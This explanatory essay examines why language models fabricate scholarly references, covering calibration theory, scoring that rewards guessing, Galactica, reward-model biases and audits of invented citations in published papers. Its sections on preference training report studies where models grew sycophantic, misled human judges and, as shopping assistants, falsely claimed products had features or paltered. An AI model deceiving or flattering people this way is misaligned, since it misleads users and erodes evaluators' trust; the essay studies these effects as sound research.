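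Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, 800 about people who appear several times and 200 about people who appear once. If you collected another 1,000 statements from the same source, roughly 200 would be about people who weren't in the first collection. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. People who appear once were nearly left out, so their number indicates how many others were left out. A model trained on the first collection can't work out the new birthdays, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

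The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". But it would then say so more often than the training text does, and pretraining pushes a model to match that text. Kalai and colleagues call a model *calibrated* if the responses it rates as likely are about as common in its own output as in real text. They write the bound as

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is how far the model is from being calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

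Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of which state a birthday that appears nowhere else, and δ is 0.01. The corrections are then about 0.005 for the 364 possible wrong answers, 0.015 for sample size and 0.01 for δ. Subtracting them from 0.20 leaves 0.17, so the model would answer wrongly at least 17% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size would be 0.90, which is larger than 0.20, so the bound would be useless.

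The proof compares writing with a true-or-false test. The test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and the model's answer counts as "true" if it gives a statement more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If its training data didn't include certain people's birthdays, the model can do little better than chance on the test. It gets about half the statements wrong, so nearly every birthday it writes for these people is wrong.

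The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, but real facts often have patterns, which should help a model. The bound is useful only if the model is close to calibrated, which is common after pretraining but less common after later training.

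That last condition leaves room for improvement. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating their probability on well-learned facts, and the models hallucinated less. Kalai and colleagues say these experiments largely support the predicted relationship. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of an earlier version of the theorem gives no information once the training text is large enough, unless it is combined with a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

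### Famous and obscure papers

The theorem explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved the earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that publications tend to appear more than once. Even an uncited paper is often listed on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. The share of papers that appear only once should therefore be low, which would make the lower bound low too.

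Kalai and colleagues instead suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity, because the same parameters have to store everything else the model has learned. The theorem probably applies better to a paper's statistics than to its title, because the title appears wherever someone cites the paper, while a number from one of its tables may appear nowhere else.

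If imperfect storage is the cause, models should reproduce famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by having GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking all 100 by hand. Niimi told the model to leave any uncertain field blank, but 19 of the papers did not exist. For the other 81, references to more-cited papers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word.

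Imperfect storage explains a threshold near 1,000 citations better than the theorem does. If models made errors only on facts that appear once, the errors should mostly disappear after a few repetitions. But the test was small, covered one model and one field, and used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text. Niimi also found that the more-cited half of all 100 references scored better than the less-cited half. That comparison is weaker because it seems to count nonexistent papers as having few citations, which would partly guarantee the result.

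Larger studies support this. All ten models Naser tested invented more references when he asked for "recent and influential" work than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work, which other authors have had more time to cite. Naser also describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o invented references more than four times as often for body dysmorphic disorder as for major depression, which is much better known. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that models most often repeat references to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, an image analysis method.

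### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could teach models to admit what they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

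Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second scores 64 points to the first's 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

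*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the 3-point penalty, the guesser in the example would score 64 − 108 = −44, while the cautious model would still score 60.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that every question should state the penalty, and that the main tests should use it, not just specialist tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

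The *Nature* version tests the idea on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and gave no answer if the two disagreed. All four models made fewer errors with the safeguard but also gave fewer right answers, which lowered their accuracy, the usual measure. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at the 3-point and 9-point penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

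This shows that ordinary scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how many of today's errors such scoring causes. Hallucination rates have fallen a lot while most tests still used it. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

### Galactica

In November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022, *Galactica*) believed that carefully selected text would make a better model than a mass of web pages, so they built it from a collection in which 48 million papers made up 83% of the text.

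They also reformatted the citations in that text, putting each cited paper's title and first author's surname between special opening and closing markers. A user could type a sentence and the opening marker, and Galactica would fill in a paper. The developers had tried identifying each paper by an arbitrary code instead. Titles led to more accurate citations, but the smaller versions of the model were more likely to invent titles than codes.

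Taylor and colleagues tested how often Galactica named the right paper, and compared it with search systems:

| Test | Smallest Galactica | Largest Galactica | Best search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 7.0% | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Paper that introduced a concept in another field | 6.4% | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Paper cited at a given point in an article | 7.1% | 36.6% | 8.2% |

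The largest version easily beat the search systems, but still missed the cited paper in almost two-thirds of the article passages. Not all of these misses were inventions, because a different real paper can sometimes suit the same sentence. The smaller versions were also biased towards popular papers. This bias shrank as the model grew, as one would expect if a larger model has room to store more obscure ones.

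On the day of the release, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Galactica would produce a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything", according to a Technology Review article quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* quotes him as saying, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". The article also reports that Galactica credited real researchers with papers that don't exist.

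Another user asked for an article about bears in space. According to Futurism's *Language Moron*, Galactica described a Soviet bear called Bars that flew on Sputnik 2. The spacecraft was real, but it carried a dog called Laika. As in the marketing reference, the model put an invented detail into a real setting.

On 17 November, three days after the launch, Meta's project partner Papers with Code announced that it had paused the Galactica demo. Researchers could still get the models. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that LeCun defended Galactica as a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car.

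The comparison holds for a researcher writing about a familiar subject, who can spot a wrong reference as a driver can see the road. It is less convincing for someone using Galactica to learn a new subject. Black's complaint is based on a few topics and doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

Pretraining on real papers was apparently enough to make Galactica cite papers that don't exist. Its developers had selected its training text carefully, so web rumours probably don't explain most of the invented papers. The Galactica paper describes no preference training, so judges' tastes aren't needed to explain them either.

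### Search, reasoning and checking

Taylor and colleagues expected that larger models would still need to look up fine details, and many chatbots now search the web, which lets them copy a reference instead of composing it. But *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still invent or corrupt details as it processes the results.

Search can also replace an invented reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim. A search engine finds documents that match the words of a query, so the references it returns usually exist and are usually on topic. But the model may have written the claim from what it learned in training, and the paper may not say the same thing. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* cites an older test, ALCE, in which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations.

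Reasoning before answering helps with some errors more than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the DeepSeek-V3 model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out and counted one. Spelling works because the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Reasoning can't recover a paper's page numbers if the model hasn't stored them, though it may lead the model to search for them or leave them out.

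Software can check references after the model has written them. Naser's program looks up each one in three databases and scores the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. It counts a reference as confirmed if it scores 80 or more. In a sample of 75 references that the program classed as invented, a web search found that 8 were real.

Agreement between models is another useful sign that a reference is real. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. This makes sense if models store the same famous papers but make up different false ones, as they did with Kalai's dissertation. But a real paper that is obscure will often fail this test.

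Simply asking a model whether a reference is valid works badly. *GhostCite* gave twelve models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the best model judged 56 of the 100 correctly. It got that score by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

These checks can catch a paper that doesn't exist, but they don't compare the paper with the sentence that cites it.

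## Rewards for sounding right, and whether the result is bullshit

Pretraining explains how a language model can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Later training could in principle stop the model from sounding sure without grounds. But preference training rewards the answers that judges like, and judges who can't check an answer may like it for how it sounds.

### How judges' tastes become a reward

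People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They collect judges' choices between pairs of answers and adjust the reward model until its scores predict those choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a score *r* for each answer in place of a strength for each chatbot. Nothing in it refers to truth. If judges choose authoritative answers more often, for whatever reason, those answers get higher scores. Suppose judges notice some errors but not all, so that being correct adds 0.8 to an answer's score while an authoritative style adds 1.2:

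| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong and plain | 0 |
| Correct and plain | 0.8 |
| Wrong and authoritative | 1.2 |
| Correct and authoritative | 2.0 |

The wrong authoritative answer outscores the correct plain one by 0.4, which means that judges would choose it about 60% of the time.

Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

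new probability = old probability × e^(β*r*) / *Z*

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model gave the correct plain answer 80% of the time before training and the wrong authoritative one 20% of the time, the share of wrong answers rises to 27% when β is 1, 65% when it is 5 and 93% when it is 10. A 60–40 preference among judges for the authoritative answer can therefore lead the trained model to give it almost every time.

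Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the same example, 16 draws would include at least one wrong authoritative answer 97% of the time. Whenever that happened, developers would keep a wrong answer, even if it scored only slightly higher than the others.

Rewarding an authoritative tone doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The best-scoring answer in the table is both correct and authoritative in tone, and training favours it whenever the model can write it. The harm comes on questions the model can't answer, where an authoritative wrong answer scores higher than a plain wrong one, so training makes wrong answers sound as authoritative as right ones.

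Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than answers that don't. They tested this on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), not on style. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, publicly available reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

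Checking whether judges agree with one another won't reveal a taste they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from raters' working conditions, which affect many raters at once. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.)

### Hedges and jargon in reward models

Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, sometimes low enough that a correct answer scores below a wrong one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

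A direct correct answer can reasonably score above a hedged correct one, as it does in Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking. But a hedged correct answer should still score above a wrong one, and a wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged than when it is confident.

This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in each reward model's internal numbers that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The penalty for hedging shrank, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. But corrections can go too far. Several of the newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

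Reward models can also exaggerate a weak human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection of training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. To isolate the effect of jargon, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, for example by turning a remark about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the resulting pairs.

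The study covered five features: jargon, vagueness, length, list formatting and flattery. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. In ordinary training data, jargon may accompany qualities that people do want, such as detail, so the reward model may learn to reward the jargon itself.

Vagueness produced about as much disagreement as jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are not penalized because they are harder to prove wrong. If reward models score "I'm not sure" lower and broad, unspecific claims higher, training would push models away from hedges that express real doubt and towards something like performed hedges. That would fit the essays Bakhshi studied, but no experiment has traced the pattern in those essays to this kind of training.

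### Whether approval rises faster than correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a time the best-known evidence that preference training teaches models to persuade. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. People approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the output after the models' preference training, but its correctness barely changed. The share of wrong output that people accepted rose by up to 24 points for the stories and by 18 points for the programs.

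Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiment had a serious flaw. Wen and colleagues' software cut the stories so short during training that the model had too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

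When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main problem. They repeated only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

Preference training can therefore raise accuracy a good deal when the reward model has enough information to judge it. Without that information, only persuasiveness can raise the score. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. Users who ask about unfamiliar subjects have little information with which to judge the answers, much like the reward model that had no access to the story.

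On tasks where software checks the answer, developers can avoid rewarding a model for merely sounding right. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and confident comments in the code don't change the result. A literature review has no such test, so its reward still depends on someone's judgment.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

That judgment often comes from a language model. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested whether confident wording affects the scores these models give research papers. They took 504 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference, half accepted and half rejected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident version and a more cautious version of each paper, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

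| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious | Confident minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.78 |

All six models scored the confident versions higher on average. They also gave them higher marks for soundness and evidence, which the rewriting was not supposed to affect. The gaps are small compared with the variation between repeated reviews of the same paper, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.2 points, but they can still change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

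The comparison with the originals gives stronger evidence of a penalty for caution than of a reward for confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals above the confident versions.

One reason may be that the cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. (Hyland's counts were far higher than 1.5 even in engineering, so his method probably caught many more hedges.) The cautious versions may have read strangely simply because they had nine times as many hedges as the originals.

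To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used software to insert or delete such words by fixed rules. Each cell shows the percentage of papers that scored higher after the edit, followed by the percentage that scored lower:

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
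| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered scores for all three models, which fits a bias against caution. But adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered scores, whereas a bias toward confidence would have raised them. A sentence that contains both "clearly" and "may" is awkward and slightly contradictory, so bad prose may explain the lower scores. The software added the hedges in the same mechanical way, so bad prose may explain part of their effect too. Deleting boosters is less likely to spoil a sentence, and that edit made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

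The cautious versions also departed further from the originals in content. On an automatic measure of factual agreement, where 1 is the maximum, they scored 0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident versions. When hedges and boosters were removed from the comparison, the cautious versions' score rose only to 0.935. In one sample passage, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", which is a weaker claim. A human reviewer might also think less of a paper that makes the weaker claim.

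The experiment is good evidence that heavy hedging lowers the scores these models give, but weaker evidence that they reward confidence itself. Testing a version with the same number of inserted words, but none that express doubt, would help show how much of the penalty is for clumsy writing.

Style doesn't always have much effect on whether a model judges a story to be fake. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, rewrote true celebrity stories in the style of hard news and asked models whether the stories were fake. The verdicts changed only a little, and in no consistent direction.

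### Error, lying and bullshit

If training rewards a model for sounding right, one possible name for the false statements that result is "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

Imagine three tour guides who each tell visitors that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows. One believes it and is wrong. Another knows it is false and is lying. The third neither knows nor cares whether it is true, but tells the story because visitors enjoy it. Frankfurt would call the third guide's story bullshit, even if it happened to be true.

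Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The bullshitter hides a lack of interest in getting the facts right, rather than a particular fact. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes of such a speaker, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this idea to language models in a paper also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They object to the words "lying" and "hallucinating" because such descriptions shape how policymakers and the public understand the technology. Their argument has three premises:

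1. Text produced without concern for its truth is bullshit.
2. Language models cannot themselves be concerned with truth.
3. Their designers made them to produce text that looks like statements of fact, without any actual concern for truth.

Hicks and colleagues conclude that language models produce at least *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. *Hard* bullshit, which is closer to the passage from Frankfurt, also requires an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing.

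The argument applies to true statements as well as false ones. A correct mathematical proof written by a model would be soft bullshit, even if a computer had checked every step, so a reader can't use the label to decide which of a model's answers to doubt. A published reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, questions whether Frankfurt's category applies to language models at all.

Another objection is that models carry information about what is true. A model that gives a false answer in conversation may assign a high probability to the right one when a researcher asks differently. Hicks and colleagues could reply that having information is different from caring about it. The indifferent tour guide may once have read how medieval glassmakers worked, but that doesn't help the visitors if it has no effect on the tour.

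The objection that training rewards accuracy is harder to dismiss. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, training made answers more accurate, and training on mathematics or code can reward correct results directly. A defender of the argument can reply that such a model still cares about truth no more than a thermometer cares about temperature, but people who read a thermometer need only its reading to depend on the temperature. Readers of AI-generated text can likewise ask how far a model's statements depend on the truth, and the answer can differ between models, subjects and training methods.

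### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure this. They compare what a model claims with what they call its internal belief, which is the probability it puts on a statement being true when they ask about it as a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *p* is the belief, *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and *r* is the correlation between them across many statements. Suppose three speakers hold the same beliefs about four statements:

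| Belief that the statement is true | Honest speaker's claim | Liar's claim | Indifferent speaker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | True | False | True |
| 80% | True | False | False |
| 20% | False | True | False |
| 10% | False | True | True |
| **Correlation** | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Liars claim the opposite of what they believe, so their claims depend on their beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, and both have a low index. Honest mistakes also give a low index, because the claims still follow the speaker's beliefs.

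Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A customer asked for a feature, such as 5G, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest product. It might say that the product had the feature, say that it didn't, or leave the question open. The table shows how often the Llama 3 assistant told the customer that the product had it:

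| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to make a positive claim about a product that had the feature than about one that lacked it. After training, the difference was 30 points. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The assistant's internal beliefs changed much less than its claims, which suggests that training weakened the link between its beliefs and its claims rather than confusing it about the products. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

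Liang and colleagues also counted specific ways of misleading people. The largest increase, 57.8%, was in *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%. On a broader set of 2,400 tasks for many kinds of assistant, each form of bullshit rose by only about 8 to 10%. These counts are less reliable than the results in the table, because a language model did the labelling and human raters agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

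The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could find out what they had bought. Rewarding their later reactions, or accuracy directly, might produce a different result. The measure of belief is also questionable because the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is just another output.

Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that all AI-generated text is equally bullshit. The same model's statements matched the information it had fairly closely before this training and much less closely after it. On this view, an invented reference is bullshit if the model has information that casts doubt on the paper and cites it confidently anyway. Without such information, the reference is closer to an honest mistake. The models in *GhostCite* were poor at telling valid references from invalid ones, so many invented references may be mistakes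 of this kind.

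## How often the text is wrong: invented references and overstated findings

An invented reference misleads readers whether it is bullshit or an honest mistake. Several audits in 2026 counted invented references in scientific papers. They all found that these have become much more common since 2023, but their totals differ widely. A model can also cite a real paper and overstate its findings, for example by leaving out that a drug trial included only young adults. Fewer researchers have measured overstated findings, which are harder to detect than invented references.

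### A rise in references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. (This is not the Zhao of SciArena.) Several of them had worked with Kusumegi on the *Science* study of preprints, and they again used arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They also added a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical research.

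Their software searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large research indexes, for each reference's title and found 95.1% of the titles. Many of the others were non-academic sources or titles the software had misread. Removing the non-academic sources and rereading the titles left 1.54% unmatched, and the team searched for these on Google Scholar.

Even after all this, an unmatched title may belong to a real work in an obscure journal. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the method's normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 14 in every 1,000 are unmatched now. About 4 in 1,000 are probably invented, although the method can't show which of the 14 they are.

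The data end in August 2025, when the excess was as follows:

| Collection | Share of references probably invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued until December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. (The number for PubMed Central seems to be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive.)

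Zhao and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate. They checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counted as real. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. Google Scholar already lists a growing number of works that papers cite but nobody seems to have written.

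Language models are probably the main cause of the excess, because invented references were more common in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields) and in individual papers with more of those signs. The excess could also partly reflect other changes after 2022, such as more citations of work too new to be in the indexes.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper therefore has a mostly sound reference list with one or two entries that can't be traced. If the list has 40 references, a reader who checks three will probably find nothing wrong.

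Less experienced researchers were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones. When an invented reference named identifiable researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications than researchers named in real references from the same month and field. This fits how models compose references, since a prolific researcher's name is a more probable continuation than an obscure researcher's.

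### Invented references found one at a time

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University identified individual invented references instead of estimating their number, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team examined about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made available between January 2023 and February 2026.

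For each reference with an identifier, such as a DOI, software retrieved the record behind the identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If they differed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

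The software checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. Human reviewers who examined a sample found that the system was right 91% of the time, so perhaps 3,700 of the 4,046 are real inventions. Even so, the trend is steep:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

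Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that such references are spread thinly across papers. One exception was a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery. Of the 30 references the team checked in it, 18 did not exist, although they named real urologists and suited the paper's narrow topic. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews matter more than most papers because doctors and clinical guideline writers often read them instead of the original studies.

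Topaz's team did not establish what caused the increase. The steep rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of ChatGPT would have started to appear, given the usual delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But CIDRAP reports that the team found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

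### Why the totals differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Their estimated rate for that month, one invented reference in 370, is about twenty times the rate Topaz's team found at the end of 2025, when roughly one in 7,700 of the references it checked was invented.

Much of the gap probably comes from references without identifiers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, which compares the two methods, gives the number of references in the Lancet papers as 125.6 million (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Topaz's team could check only the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the check missed any reference to one unless a model had made up an identifier or copied one from another paper. The 28.5 million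 unchecked references could easily account for the difference. If nearly all the invented references were among them, only about 1.2% of the unchecked references would have to be invented to produce Zhao and colleagues' rate.

The filters must also have removed some fabricated references, since a search designed to avoid false accusations usually misses many. Practical Neurology notes that the validation measured precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated) but not recall (the share of fabricated references that the system flagged).

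The 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum, and the 146,932 as an estimate of the total that depends on the normal error rate staying constant. The sharp increase appears in both audits in mid-2024, which is fairly strong evidence of a real rise because their methods have different weaknesses.

### How detectors mislead

An audit without a baseline or a careful check by hand can report a large problem that comes mostly from its own software. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no real work. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter rechecked the same papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports that this second check found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

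The first audit extracted its citations from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the software treated the next word as part of the DOI, failed to find the resulting identifier and recorded it as invented. Fragments of tables and captions also ended up in the list of citations. The second audit used the papers' source files, where the references are intact.

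The first audit flagged 939 citations, none of which turned out to be fabricated. It also missed all 13 real fabrications, nine of them because the software extracted no citations from the papers that contained them.

Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which seems different from the larger audits, where they were thinly spread. With so few cases, two careless teams could produce this pattern. İlter was the only person who made the final judgments, with help from Anthropic's Claude, so someone else might have counted slightly differently.

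False alarms are a serious problem because invented references are rare. Suppose 14 in every 10,000 references are invented, and a program catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will flag about 114 references, of which about 100 are real. Counting every flag as an invented reference would overstate the problem about eightfold. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the flags that their method produced before ChatGPT.

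Checking by hand also solves the problem but takes a lot of work. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Their software flagged at least one suspicious reference in 2,950 papers. When the researchers looked up the references themselves, they confirmed an invented one in only 295 of those papers, or 10%. The share was 5% among papers with one flag and 77% among those with four or more.

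The number of papers confirmed to contain an invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings studied, the share was 3.7%. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had found one invented reference and looked only at references that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, so the real numbers are probably higher.

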